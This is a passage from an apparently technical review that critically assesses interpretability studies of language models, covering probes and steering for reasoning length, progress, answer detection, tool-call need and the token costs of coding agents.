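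To rule that out, they multiplied the end marker's logit by a fixed factor instead of steering. A factor of 0.8 made all five models reason far longer, up to about 16,000 tokens, and almost never reach an answer. A factor of 2 had little effect in most models, but in the 7-billion-parameter one it cut reasoning to about 1,000 tokens and lowered accuracy from 92% to 56%. They take this as a sign that planning causes the change in the end marker, rather than the reverse.

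The comparison doesn't support that conclusion. Multiplying by 0.8 lowers a logit of 20 by 4, which cuts the marker's odds by a factor of about 55, but it lowers a logit of 5 by only 1, which cuts the odds by a factor of less than 3. The size of the change therefore depends on the arbitrary level of the logits and may be far larger than anything steering produces. A fair test would raise the end marker's logit by the same small amount that steering does and check whether the reasoning changes as much.

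#### The same direction on science and code

The researchers applied the MATH direction to 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and shortened the reasoning with little loss of accuracy. They also tried it on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on LiveCodeBench. The table gives the average number of reasoning tokens.

| Model | GPQA, λ = −0.2 | GPQA, no steering | GPQA, λ = 0.2 | Code, λ = −0.2 | Code, no steering | Code, λ = 0.2 |
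|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled 1.5B | 959 | 7,428 | 7,785 | 9,177 | 10,423 | 11,070 |
| Distilled 7B | 1,022 | 6,998 | 8,380 | 1,905 | 8,964 | 10,233 |
| Distilled 14B | 886 | 6,366 | 5,137 | 6,733 | 7,299 | 6,494 |
| Distilled 32B | 266 | 5,881 | 7,274 | 3,960 | 6,802 | 8,340 |
| QwQ-32B | 6,490 | 8,088 | 9,863 | 5,523 | 6,338 | 8,346 |

In four of the five models, steering along a direction derived from maths problems changes reasoning length as expected on science and code problems. In the 14-billion-parameter model, steering either way along it shortens the reasoning.

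This is weak evidence of a general signal for length, because every task uses the same end marker. The researchers report no comparison with a random vector of the same size or with a direction fitted on the new task. Strong steering also lowers accuracy as well as shortening the reasoning. At λ = −0.2, accuracy on GPQA falls from 34% to 6% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 56% to 17% in the 32-billion-parameter one, both below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options.

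More importantly, steering can't show whether the model's own hidden states vary along this direction when it works on an MMLU question or a bug. Testing that would require applying the MATH length probe to those tasks. The closest test the researchers ran used 100 general requests from AlpacaEval, each paired with a version altered by an attack that makes models reason for longer. The probe predicted longer reasoning for the altered versions, but the attack also changes the text, so a surface cue could explain the difference.

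### Twelve tasks and a much weaker forecast

*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* reports less favourable results. The researchers tested length probes on twelve tasks, including mathematics, logic puzzles, common-sense questions and science, in Qwen3-32B and a version of Qwen2.5 7B. They had trained the latter on the same tasks with reinforcement learning, which made its reasoning shorter and more regular. Their probe is a small network instead of a weighted sum, so a poor score can't be explained by the probe being linear. They describe one network per layer for each quantity, which suggests that the same length probe covered all twelve tasks.

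The probes predicted the length of the reasoning poorly from its first hidden states on most tasks. The clear exceptions were Parity and Subsum, which both use lists of numbers. In Parity, the model counts how often a digit appears and says whether the total is even or odd. The reasoning in both tasks grows with the input, so a probe only needs to detect the length of the list.

In the Cycle task, the prompt lists one-way links that form either one large ring or two rings half that size, and the model has to say whether a path connects two given points. It follows the links one at a time, so the length of its reasoning depends on how far apart the points are, and two prompts of equal length can need very different amounts of work. The model has no shortcut for estimating that work in advance, because finding the distance means tracing the path, which solves the problem.

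The researchers found no sign that models work out the answer in advance. On Parity, a probe for the final answer was about 50% accurate, no better than guessing, until the model had counted the last digit. Its accuracy then jumped to 97% in the smaller model and 94% in Qwen3-32B.

#### How both results can hold

Early hidden states may contain features such as the topic, difficulty and length of the question, but not the result of working through it. If so, reasoning length will look predictable wherever it correlates with those features. MATH runs from routine exercises to hard competition problems, so recognising the type of problem helps a lot in predicting length. Common-sense questions vary much less, and a narrower range lowers the correlation even if the probe is equally good. If the predictable part of length varied only a third as much as in MATH, with the same random variation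 on top, the correlation would drop from 0.84 to 0.46.

A probe's score also depends on whether its forecasts are compared with the length of a single answer or the average length of several. If answers to the same question vary in length as much as the averages for different questions do, a perfect forecast of each question's average would have a correlation of only 0.71 with the length of a single answer, but 0.94 with the average of eight. The earlier study sampled eight answers per problem, and if the researchers used the average as their label, that alone would make its probes look considerably better.

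The results on maths problems still conflict. MATH is among the twelve tasks, yet the researchers list only Parity and Subsum as exceptions to the generally poor forecasts. They converted the maths problems to multiple choice, which lets a model test the options instead of deriving an answer, and they used different models and probes. Running both probes on the same answers would show whether these differences explain the conflict.

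Even without a good length forecast, early states can help identify questions that need no reasoning. The researchers let Qwen3-32B answer directly whenever the final-answer probe was confident within the first five tokens. The model skipped its reasoning on 16% of common-sense questions and 12% of MMLU questions but never on Parity, and average accuracy fell by 0.03 points. This rule depends on whether an answer is already available, not on an estimate of how long the reasoning would be.

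### What models say about their own length

Reply length can also be predicted in models that don't produce long reasoning. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to predict the length of an ordinary chat model's reply from its hidden states at the end of the request. The predictions correlated strongly with the actual lengths in the chat models, and less strongly in their base versions. When they trained a network on one collection of chat requests and tested it on another, accuracy fell but the correlation stayed clearly positive.

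This does test transfer outside mathematics, though between two collections of the same kind. Dong and colleagues also fitted probes to the number of steps in maths solutions, and those transferred between two maths datasets. They didn't test whether a probe for the length of chat replies ranks maths problems by the number of steps, or the reverse. They also had the models pick the most likely token every time, so each request has only one possible reply, which removes the random variation that limits forecasts for reasoning models. A text-only predictor would probably do well here too, because a request for an essay differs so obviously from a request for a definition.

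Dong and colleagues then asked the models to estimate the length of their answers before giving them. The base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the actual lengths, even after several worked examples, and the chat models' estimates were only slightly better. The probes did far better than either. They conclude that models have more information about their upcoming answers than they can report.

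The comparison somewhat favours the probe, which learns from many labelled examples, while the model has to give its estimate in tokens, a unit that rarely appears in ordinary text. Asking for an estimate also changes the prompt, and the researchers compared the estimate with the length of a reply to the original prompt. Still, a model that could use an internal forecast should at least rank its long replies above its short ones, and the base models couldn't. Evidently, a model answering a question about itself can't always use information that a probe can decode.

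### The lasting influence of the first word

The choice of first token also complicates any forecast made before it. *Beyond the Opening* reports that three R1-distilled models begin most of their reasoning with one of four words. "Okay" and "Alright" tend to introduce long reasoning, and "To" and "First" short reasoning. Forcing a model to start with a particular word changed the length accordingly, so the word affects the length and is not just a sign of how hard the question is.

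The obvious explanation is that a different first word leads to different sentences, which make the solution longer or shorter. To test this, the researchers took reasoning that had begun with "Okay" or "Alright", replaced that word, kept the next 199 tokens unchanged and let the model continue. The table shows how many more tokens the models wrote on GSM8K.

| Model | Original first word | Changed to "To" | Changed to "First" |
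|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1,461 | 419 | 525 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 1,019 | 483 | 347 |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 1,348 | 683 | 666 |

Replacing one word 200 tokens earlier cuts the remaining reasoning by at least half, while accuracy falls by at most about 3 points. The reverse replacement lengthens the remaining reasoning. In the smallest model, replacing "To" or "First" with an opener associated with longer reasoning increased the remaining reasoning from 48 tokens to about 500.

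The 10% of positions where the first word of the reasoning matters most account for 69% to 82% of its total effect on the model's next-token predictions. When the researchers stopped the model from attending to that word at the most sensitive positions, the gap in length between reasoning that began with "First" and reasoning that began with "Okay" shrank by 51% to 96%.

The effect also appears outside mathematics. Switching to a short opener while keeping the next 199 tokens fixed reduced the remaining reasoning by 5% to 13% on HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, and by 15% to 42% on FOLIO, a set of logic problems.

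These results suggest another explanation for the length probes. The hidden state at the start of the reasoning determines the probabilities of the first word. Suppose the model writes about 1,500 tokens on a question when it opens with "Okay" and 500 when it opens with "To". If the probability of "Okay" is q, and the model opens with "To" otherwise, the average length is about 500 + 1,000q tokens. A probe that picked up only q would then predict length quite well, although q may reflect a stylistic habit more than an estimate of the work ahead.

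The steering results in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* hint at this. Steering towards short reasoning lowered the score of "Alright" by 0.20, while the scores of "Hmm", "Oh" and "Wait" changed by about 0.0001 or less. In one example, the unsteered 32-billion-parameter distilled model began with "Okay" and used 2,253 tokens to add up an alternating series. With steering, it began with "First" and solved the problem in a few sentences. In another example, QwQ-32B began with "Okay" both with and without steering, but steering still shortened its reasoning.

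A direction that favours "Okay" over "First" would lengthen reasoning in maths, code and logic, so it too could pass a test of cross-task steering. Researchers could check for this by scoring the length probe only among answers that begin with the same word, and by starting to steer after the first word.

### How much is left

A running measure of progress is harder to interpret because a model could produce one in at least three ways: by estimating how much work remains, by counting how much it has written, or by detecting that it has found an answer. In most solutions, all three change together.

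Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, trained linear probes to predict how much of its reasoning a model has completed. They had three small models solve about 25,000 maths problems, divided each solution into ten equal parts and trained the probes to identify which part a hidden state came from. They excluded solutions of more than 16,000 tokens from training and tested the probes on them separately. The table shows the results for a middle layer, with the error in tenths of the solution.

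| Model | Accuracy, up to 16,000 tokens | Accuracy, longer | Average error, up to 16,000 tokens | Average error, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | 31% | 13% | 1.57 | 2.95 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 30% | 25% | 1.43 | 1.60 |
| Qwen3 4B | 36% | 21% | 1.09 | 2.02 |

Always guessing the fifth tenth would be right 10% of the time, with an average error of 2.5 tenths. All three probes do much better than that on ordinary solutions, but they get worse on long ones, where the DeepScaleR probe has a larger error than the constant guess.

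A probe that mostly tracked elapsed position would fail in this way. Suppose solutions average 5,000 tokens and one runs to 20,000. A predictor that divides the current position by the average length would reach 100% a quarter of the way through and stay there, and its error would average 37.5 percentage points over the whole solution.

Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues compared their probes with a baseline of this kind on another set of maths solutions. In DeepScaleR, the best of six probes had an average error of 15.7 points on shorter solutions, against 18.5 for the baseline. On solutions of more than 16,000 tokens, the probe's error was 32.0 and the baseline's was 31.7, so the probes add little to elapsed position in this model. In the two Qwen models, the best probe did much better than the baseline on long solutions (15.0 points against 22.2, and 13.7 against 36.7), and elapsed position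 can't explain that advantage. But each of these comparisons uses only 30 or 40 long solutions, and choosing the best of six probes after the fact makes the probes look more accurate than they are.

When the researchers stopped a solution partway and let the model finish it eight times, the implied progress at the stopping point varied by only 3 to 7 points on average. Randomness is therefore not the main obstacle to estimating progress, and a better estimate should be possible if the hidden states contain the information.

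A modest error in estimating progress can cause a large error in estimating the remaining work. If a model has written k tokens and completed a share p of its reasoning, it has k(1 − p)/p tokens left. After 3,000 tokens with p = 0.30, that is 7,000 tokens. If the estimate of p is off by up to 16 percentage points in either direction, the estimate of remaining tokens could be anywhere from about 3,500 to 18,400.

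#### Progress reports outside mathematics

The researchers also trained the models to write a percentage at intervals while reasoning about maths. The best version had an average error of 16 points, compared with 24 for the best simple position baseline. They then tested these reports on five kinds of non-mathematical puzzle, such as keeping track of shuffled objects. The best model's error was again 16 points, which looks like good transfer.

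On the puzzles, however, a baseline that used only the position and the typical length for each kind of puzzle had an error of 6 points. For the smallest model, its error was below 1 point, which means that nearly all solutions to the same kind of puzzle had the same length. The trained models solved at most 2% of these puzzles, so many of the solutions may have run until they hit a token limit. The test is therefore weak evidence about whether progress signals carry over. It also examined what the models wrote, not what a probe could read from their hidden states.

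### Remaining work or an answer already found

Reasoning models often find the right answer and then keep going, checking it or solving the problem again. They may write thousands of tokens after the necessary work is done. A signal that tracks the necessary work left should drop to zero once the model finds the answer, while a signal that tracks how many tokens the model will still write need not change.

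Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ROM*, looked for a change in Qwen3 8B at the end of its first correct solution to a problem. They located this point in 61 responses to MATH500 problems and trained a linear probe to distinguish the 20 tokens before it from the 20 after it. The probe was 86% accurate on held-out responses, with an AUROC of 0.93.

Their controls are stronger than those in the other studies. A classifier that used only a token's position did no better than chance, as expected, because the two groups are next to each other and the correct solution can end anywhere. So the probe can't just be counting elapsed tokens. A classifier that used only words and pairs of words reached 63%, and the hidden-state probe still reached 85% after the researchers removed everything these word features could predict. The wording therefore accounts for some of the signal, but less than half.

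The probe might still detect only that the model has finished an attempt. To check, Wang and colleagues compared the ends of correct and wrong attempts, where the model uses similar closing phrases. The probe's average score was 0.80 after correct attempts and 0.36 after wrong ones. A new probe, trained to separate the two, reached an AUROC of 0.87 on 725 endings, compared with 0.54 for a classifier based on words. The new probe also reached 0.85 within 11 solutions in which the model failed at first and then succeeded, so differences between easy and hard problems can't fully explain the result.

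This is good evidence that the hidden states encode whether the model has reached a correct answer, but not that they encode an estimate of remaining work. The labels mark only whether a correct solution has appeared, and a success signal like those other researchers have read from the question could produce the same scores. A test could distinguish a measure of the tokens left from a signal for having found an answer by comparing points that all come after a correct answer, some just before the model stops and others thousands of tokens earlier. The measure of tokens left would differ between these points, while the signal for having found an answer would not.

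Wang and colleagues then built a detector that reads the hidden states at every token and stops the reasoning once it detects that the model has found a sufficient answer. The detector is a small network that also uses information from earlier tokens, and they trained a separate one for each of five models. QwQ generated all the training solutions, and the other models only processed that text. Those models' detectors therefore learned to recognise a finished solution in text that their own model had not written, which makes it even less likely that they read a plan for the rest of the reasoning.

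QwQ's first attempt was correct in 273 of the 284 training solutions. A detector could have learned to stop after one attempt regardless of the answer, so the researchers added examples with a wrong attempt before the right one.

The researchers trained the detectors on MATH500 alone and then applied them to science questions from GPQA and to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. In Qwen3 8B, average length fell from 5,791 to 3,908 tokens on GPQA and from 2,784 to 1,009 on MMLU-Pro. Accuracy rose from 38% to 45% on GPQA and from 77% to 79% on MMLU-Pro. These accuracy gains are hard to interpret because the researchers cut off every answer at 8,192 tokens, so a model that stops early and answers will score higher than one that runs out of tokens, whatever the reason for stopping.

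Dynasor, a comparison method, repeatedly asks the model for its current answer and ends the reasoning once that answer stops changing. On MMLU-Pro, it nearly matched the detector in Gemma 4 12B, where Dynasor reached 73% accuracy with 1,790 tokens and the detector reached 74% with 1,633. In Qwen3 8B, Dynasor was about as accurate as the detector but used twice as many tokens. Because the detector worked on science questions, a signal that the model has found its answer is the most promising candidate for something that carries over from maths to other tasks. Fixing a reported bug would be a harder test, since a program that looks finished may still fail when the model runs it.

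## Tool need and the cost of agent tasks

A model needs a tool for a task if it can't reliably solve the task alone but can with the tool's help. Need therefore depends on the model. A large model may multiply two three-digit numbers correctly every time, while a small one needs a calculator.

The model has probability p₀ of succeeding without the tool and p₁ with it. The gain from a call is p₁ − p₀, and the model needs the tool when p₀ is low and p₁ is high. If a user asks what their neighbour had for breakfast, p₀ and p₁ are both close to zero, so searching the web would be pointless. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu (2026) similarly distinguishes the need for a call from its utility, and trains a separate estimator for each on hidden states.

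Whether a model needs a tool is also separate from whether it decides to call one, which tool it picks, and what resources the call uses. A tool may charge a fee, takes time to respond, and returns tokens that the model has to process again at every later step.

### Reading need from the hidden state

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, built a set of tasks that vary in how much a model needs a tool. A model might need one because a calculation is too large, it doesn't know a fact, or a procedure has too many steps to follow reliably. The easy tasks include adding 20 and 20 and naming the capital of France. The hard ones include arithmetic with trillions, questions about invented places, and predicting the output of a program that loops 111 times. Every task comes with a suitable tool. Without tools, six open-weight models solved an average of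 69% of the easy tasks, 54% of the medium ones and 16% of the hard ones.

The researchers had each model answer the tasks without tools and labeled the ones it failed as needing a tool. They then trained a linear probe to predict these labels from the hidden states of all layers at the last token of the prompt. They used 900 tasks for training and 2,250 others for testing. The AUROC ranged from 0.89 in the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, to 0.96 in Qwen3 14B. Probes that used only a middle layer reached 0.84 to 0.92.

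These scores are higher than most scores for expected success on maths problems, but the tasks make prediction easier. A hard sum has longer numbers than an easy one, for example. The probes still scored 0.83 to 0.96 within a single difficulty level, but each level mixes 15 kinds of task. A model may nearly always fail at one kind and succeed at another, so a probe could score well by detecting only the kind of task. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled out surface cues to difficulty. They don't compare the probes with a predictor that uses only the kind of task, its level and its length, which would show how much the hidden states add.

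#### Guiding the model with the reading

The researchers then used the probe to influence the models' behaviour. If the probe predicted that a model could manage without a tool, a program began the model's reply with a sentence saying so. Otherwise, the program began the reply with a sentence saying that the model needed a tool. The model wrote the rest and could still make the opposite choice.

Averaged over the six models, using the probe reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. Telling the models that tools were expensive reduced calls by almost as much but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points. The probe's effect on accuracy varied widely between models, from a loss of 9.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B to a gain of 5.2 for Llama 3.3 70B.

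In Qwen3 4B, the probe also worked better than asking the model whether it could solve the task without tools. When the same procedure used each method at about 0.76 calls per task, accuracy was 90.4% with the probe and 87.1% with the model's own answer.

The results don't establish Sun and colleagues' conclusion that models already know when they need tools but fail to act on it. They trained the probe on 900 records of success and failure, which the model was never given. A hidden state might encode only that a sum contains twelve-digit numbers, and the probe might have learned from the records that this model gets such sums wrong. In that case, the model would represent the size of the numbers but have no estimate of its own limits. The guidance experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, because it adds a sentence without changing the model's hidden representation of need.

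The researchers also applied the method to searching for answers to general questions, and report up to 56% fewer searches with no loss of accuracy. Much of that saving doesn't require a probe. On the question set with the 56% reduction, the probe cut searches from 670 to 297, while telling the model that it had to use tools cut them to 312. Accuracy was 39.2% with the probe and 36.0% with the instruction, a difference of eight questions out of 250. On HotpotQA, whose questions require two linked facts, the instruction led to fewer searches than the probe (367 against 404), but accuracy was 2.8 points lower.

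### Needing a tool and calling one

A model may represent that it needs a tool and still not call one. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared when four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters needed a tool with when they called one. The models answered 4,000 arithmetic problems with access to a calculator and 817 factual questions from TruthfulQA with access to a search tool.

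The researchers labelled a question as needing a tool if the model failed it even once in ten attempts without tools. A model that solves a problem 95% of the time has a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten attempts, so the label can apply to questions the model almost always gets right as well as those it cannot solve. Raising the number of attempts from 5 to 15 increased the average share of arithmetic problems labelled as needing a tool from 26% to 35%.

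The models' tool calls did not match these labels on 27% to 54% of the arithmetic problems and 31% to 42% of the factual questions. Qwen3 8B used the calculator on 1,526 problems that it had solved ten times out of ten without it. Llama 3.2 3B did not use the calculator on 1,559 problems that it could not solve reliably alone.

Cheng and colleagues trained some probes to predict whether the model needed the tool and others to predict whether it would call the tool. They scored both kinds by the Matthews correlation, which is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. The need probes scored above 0.4 at many layers and token positions on arithmetic, but at far fewer on TruthfulQA, where the wording reveals less about how hard a question is. The call probes scored above 0.4 at almost every layer and position.

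#### Two nearly orthogonal directions

In the middle layers of the two Qwen models, the direction for needing a tool and the direction for calling one were partly aligned on arithmetic. At the last token in the late layers, just before the model produces its first word, the two directions were close to orthogonal in every model. In Llama 3.1 70B, which the researchers added as a check on scale, the cosines between them at the final layer were −0.02 for arithmetic and 0.03 for TruthfulQA, about twice the typical size for random directions.

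The researchers take this right angle as an explanation of why models that register a need for a tool still fail to call one. However, the models' behaviour makes the result likely whatever the mechanism. The published counts imply a correlation between needing a tool and calling it of only −0.07 to 0.23, depending on the model and the questions, and accurate probes for two nearly unrelated labels will give nearly unrelated readings. The right angle therefore largely reflects the mismatch between need and behaviour. That mismatch doesn't explain the partial alignment in the middle layers, since the labels are the same at every layer, so something does seem to change between those layers and the output.

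Cheng and colleagues also trace most of the wrong decisions to the step from recognising need to acting on it, because the need probe was usually right when the model's behaviour was wrong. That pattern follows almost automatically from the probe's accuracy. On held-out arithmetic problems, Qwen3 8B made the wrong decision 41.6% of the time, while the probe was wrong 9.4% of the time. Even if all of the probe's errors fell on problems where the model also decided wrongly, the probe would still be right for 77% of the model's wrong decisions.

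They then forced two models to follow the probe by inserting or blocking the token that starts a tool call. The last column below shows the share of decisions that would be wrong if the model never called a tool, calculated from how often it needed one in the full set of questions.

| Model and questions | Wrong decisions, unguided | Following the probe | Never calling a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 9.4% | 14.5% |
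| Qwen3 8B, TruthfulQA | 30.5% | 19.9% | 26.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 14.8% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 28.7% | 15.9% | 27.9% |

Taking away the calculator would produce more than four fifths of the improvement for Qwen3 8B on arithmetic. The Llama results are better evidence for the probe, because never calling a tool would improve them little or not at all.

Steering along the call direction corrected 66% to 100% of the wrong decisions, so that direction clearly affects behaviour. The researchers did not steer along the need direction because, they said, no output directly reveals what a model believes about its need. But they could still have measured how often the model called tools. If adding the need direction didn't change that rate, this would be much better evidence than the cosine that the model doesn't use information about need when deciding whether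 to call a tool.

#### Deciding before reasoning

Before a model starts to reason, probes can detect its decision to call a tool. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) read the hidden states of Qwen3 4B and GLM-Z1 9B just before the first reasoning token. On two benchmarks, their probes predicted with an AUROC above 0.9 whether the model would eventually call a tool. The AUROC dipped early in the reasoning and was close to 1 by the end.

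The label is whether the model called a tool, regardless of whether it needed one. On these benchmarks, a model may also decline to call a tool because none of the available tools suits the request or because the user left out a necessary detail. A probe can therefore score well by detecting whether the request matches the tool descriptions.

Steering can make a model call a tool that doesn't help with the task. A user asked Qwen3 4B to play a song when the only tool available set the volume. The model correctly replied that it couldn't play music. When the researchers steered it towards calling a tool, it set the volume to 100. At the strongest setting, steering changed the decision about whether to call a tool in 11% to 79% of cases, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of steering. Vectors from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions.

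The steered models often reasoned for longer, both when Esakkiraja and colleagues pushed them towards a tool call and when they pushed them away from one. Across the groups of examples they report, the average length of the reasoning ranged from 0.95 to 2.3 times its original value. If the direction encoded effort, steering one way should have shortened the reasoning considerably. A conflict between the steering and the request seems a more likely cause of the longer reasoning, and many of the longer solutions do go back and forth over small details.

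*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* reports that the causal effect on which tool a model chooses is concentrated along the direction in the output layer that produces the first token of the tool's name. The choice may therefore depend on something close to a plan for the next word, which has no obvious connection with cost. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) finds that a single direction can raise or lower the overall rate of tool calls, so this direction controls the decision to call a tool.

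### Is need just low expected success?

Researchers' measures of tool need have so far mostly captured low expected success. Sun and colleagues label a task as needing a tool if the model fails a single attempt without one, and Cheng and colleagues do so if the model fails at least one of ten such attempts. Both labels depend only on p₀. Both studies provide a suitable tool, so they contain few cases where the model would fail with or without it.

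The need probe could still represent something beyond general difficulty. Sun and colleagues tested this in Qwen3 4B by training a second probe to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones, regardless of whether the model had solved them. The model was 85.5% accurate with 0.64 tool calls per task when guided by this difficulty probe, and 88.5% accurate with 0.58 when guided by the need probe. The model's own record of solving tasks therefore adds some information, although the need probe also had 50% more training examples and was the only one trained on medium tasks. The comparison separates need from general difficulty, but not from the model's own chance of success.

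A better experiment would hold the question fixed and change the tool. Suppose a model can't give the date of an obscure battle without looking it up. One version of the prompt offers a search engine, and the other offers only a calculator. The model's chance of success without tools is the same in both, but it needs the search engine and has no use for the calculator. If a probe's reading drops when the calculator replaces the search engine, the probe measures more than expected failure. If the reading stays high, the probe measures expected failure. The researcher would have to repeat this with many tools and descriptions to check that the probe isn't simply responding to the word "search".

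A researcher could also test the other direction by fitting a success probe on questions whose prompts mention no tools, then using it unchanged to predict tool need. If it predicted tool need as well as the need probe, there would be little reason to treat the two as separate signals.

Even then, neither quantity would measure effort. A model might trace a program's 111 steps correctly if it can write them all out. It would then be labeled as not needing a tool, even though running the program would save hundreds of tokens.

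### Where a coding agent's tokens go

The cost of a coding task is spread over many steps. An agent may open files, edit them and run tests dozens of times, and at each step the model normally receives the whole history again. Suppose it starts with s tokens of instructions and each step adds a tokens. Over n steps, the input comes to

total input = ns + a · n(n − 1)/2

With s = 10,000, a = 2,000 and n = 30, the total is 1.17 million tokens. If the agent takes 60 steps, the total rises to 4.14 million, about 3.5 times as many. The model might write only 15,000 tokens over 30 steps and 30,000 over 60.

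Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, measured the token use of eight models on 500 real software problems from SWE-bench Verified, with four runs per problem. On average, these tasks used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single-turn question about code, and most were input tokens. Providers charge much less for text that a model has already processed, but in an analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5, rereading such text was still the largest expense in every phase of the work.

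The total is also hard to predict because it varies between runs. On the same problem, the run that used the most tokens typically used twice as many as the run that used the fewest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. In the runs that used more tokens, the agent viewed and edited the same files more often, with little or no gain in accuracy. Developers' estimates of how long each problem would take predicted token use only weakly. Of the problems they expected to take over an hour, 11% used fewer tokens than the average problem rated at under 15 minutes.

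A signal that tracks reasoning length could miss nearly all of this. For InCoder, a programming model, the median thinking length is 91 characters per step in agentic tasks and 19,015 characters for a GPU kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor. At 91 characters per step, a 30-step task would involve 2,730 characters of thinking, about a seventh as much as the kernel, yet in the example above the model would process more than a million input tokens. Even with a perfect forecast of thinking length, ranking the two jobs by that forecast would put the kernel first, though fixing the bug might cost far more.

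Low expected success is related to token use but doesn't determine it either. Most models in the study used more tokens on the 100 problems that every model failed than on the 230 that every model solved. The gap was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about 2 million for Kimi-K2. So the number of tokens used on a likely failure depends heavily on how long a particular model keeps trying.

### Forecasting the bill

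Bai and colleagues asked the same agents to predict their token use before starting. An agent could explore the code and run commands but had to return an estimate instead of a fix. The highest correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens. That accounts for about 15% of the variation. For input tokens, the highest was 0.38, for Kimi-K2. All eight models tended to underestimate, especially for input tokens, where their predictions changed little even as the true totals reached millions.

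Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 spent more than twice as much on predicting the cost of a task as on doing the task, while GPT-5.2 spent less than 6% of the task's cost on the prediction.

These written estimates don't show how much information the hidden states contain. Dong and colleagues found that probes predicted the length of chat replies far better than the models' own estimates did. Probes might also outperform agents' written estimates. Two of the models in this study, Qwen3-Coder and Kimi-K2, have open weights, so researchers could fit a probe to their hidden states at the end of a bug report and compare its predictions with the agents' written estimates.

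Such a probe would have a limit that doesn't apply to ordinary reasoning. Much of an agent's computation goes to processing text that it hasn't seen when it starts, such as the contents of a file or the output of a failing test. The first hidden state can contain an expectation about that text but not its actual length. A forecast that the agent updates after each step would therefore have a considerable advantage.

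*TokenCast* (2026) forecasts token use during a task from outside the model. It learns from records of earlier runs and describes each segment of work with three numbers that separate the cost of rereading the starting context from the cost that the segment adds. One way to write such a description is (n, a, e), where n is the number of model calls, a the context they leave behind, and e their cost apart from the starting context. A segment that begins with x tokens of context then costs nx + e and passes on x + a. Two segments in a row combine into

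(n₁ + n₂, a₁ + a₂, e₁ + e₂ + n₂a₁)

The last term, n₂a₁, counts the tokens used to reread the first segment's text throughout the second. Suppose exploring the code is (5, 20,000, 50,000) and fixing it is (10, 10,000, 60,000), and the agent starts with 8,000 tokens. Exploring then uses 90,000 tokens and fixing uses 340,000. If the agent could do the same steps in reverse order, the total would drop from 430,000 to 280,000. A forecaster that only added up typical token counts for each kind of step would miss this difference.

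Across four benchmarks and six models, *TokenCast* reduced average forecasting error by 14.5% compared with the strongest alternative. In a replay of recorded runs, it let as many tasks finish as a fixed budget did, with 21.3% fewer tokens. This makes it a useful baseline for internal signals, because a probe that can't beat a forecast based on recorded runs may reveal nothing about token use beyond what an observer could already work out. *TokenCast* also forecasts better in a new domain, or for a new model, after learning from a few tasks in that setting, so even for an external forecaster, the relationship between a task and its token use doesn't carry over perfectly.

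### Transfer between tool use and other work

None of these studies trained a probe for effort on reasoning or coding and tested it on tool use, or did the reverse. Sun and colleagues came closest, but they tested transfer only between tasks that involve tools. In one test, they trained a probe on three of the five kinds of task within a category, such as arithmetic, and it guided the models about as well as the original probe. However, they evaluated it on all five kinds, including the three it was trained on, and they didn't train on one category and test on another.

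In their stronger test, they applied the probe from their own tasks, unchanged, to six sets of general questions with a search tool. The table gives the AUROC for Qwen3 4B.

| Questions | Probe from the original tasks | Probe fitted on the same questions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| HotpotQA | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Bamboogle | 0.68 | 0.80 |
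| MuSiQue | 0.70 | 0.64 |

The original probe transfers well to questions the researchers didn't write. On average, its margin over chance is nearly 90% of the new probes' margin. However, the new probes had at most 250 examples each, and more data might have improved them. The original tasks also included looking up facts, so the original probe had already learned from a related kind of question.

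Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' results suggest that transfer might extend further. Their direction for predicting success on trivia also worked on simple sums, so if tool need is mostly low expected success, a probe for tool need fitted only on factual questions should work on small calculations too. But their direction was of little use on word problems, so transfer from looking up facts to debugging a program is much less certain.

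A direct test would need one open-weight model and three sets of tasks: maths problems, bug reports and questions that require several searches. Researchers could label every task with the total tokens the model used, including those returned by tools. They could then train a probe to predict that total on two of the sets and test it on the third, repeating this for each set. The sets would also need to include tasks that use few tokens but are likely to fail, and tasks that use many but are almost certain to succeed. Otherwise a probe that transferred perfectly might still be measuring the model's chance of success.

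## Effort spent, effort settings and comparison with people

The number of tokens a coding agent uses on a task doesn't show whether the model had any estimate of the work. A car burns more petrol on a steep road whether or not it has a fuel gauge. When researchers report that a model works harder on hard problems, they have usually measured the effort it spent, which an observer can record from outside, and not whether the model represents that effort.

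The effort a model spends is easy to confuse with an internal estimate of effort because researchers calculate some measures of spent effort from hidden states, whether or not the model uses the result.

### Three measures of spent effort

Counting the tokens in the reasoning is the simplest measure, and within one model the count is roughly proportional to the computation.

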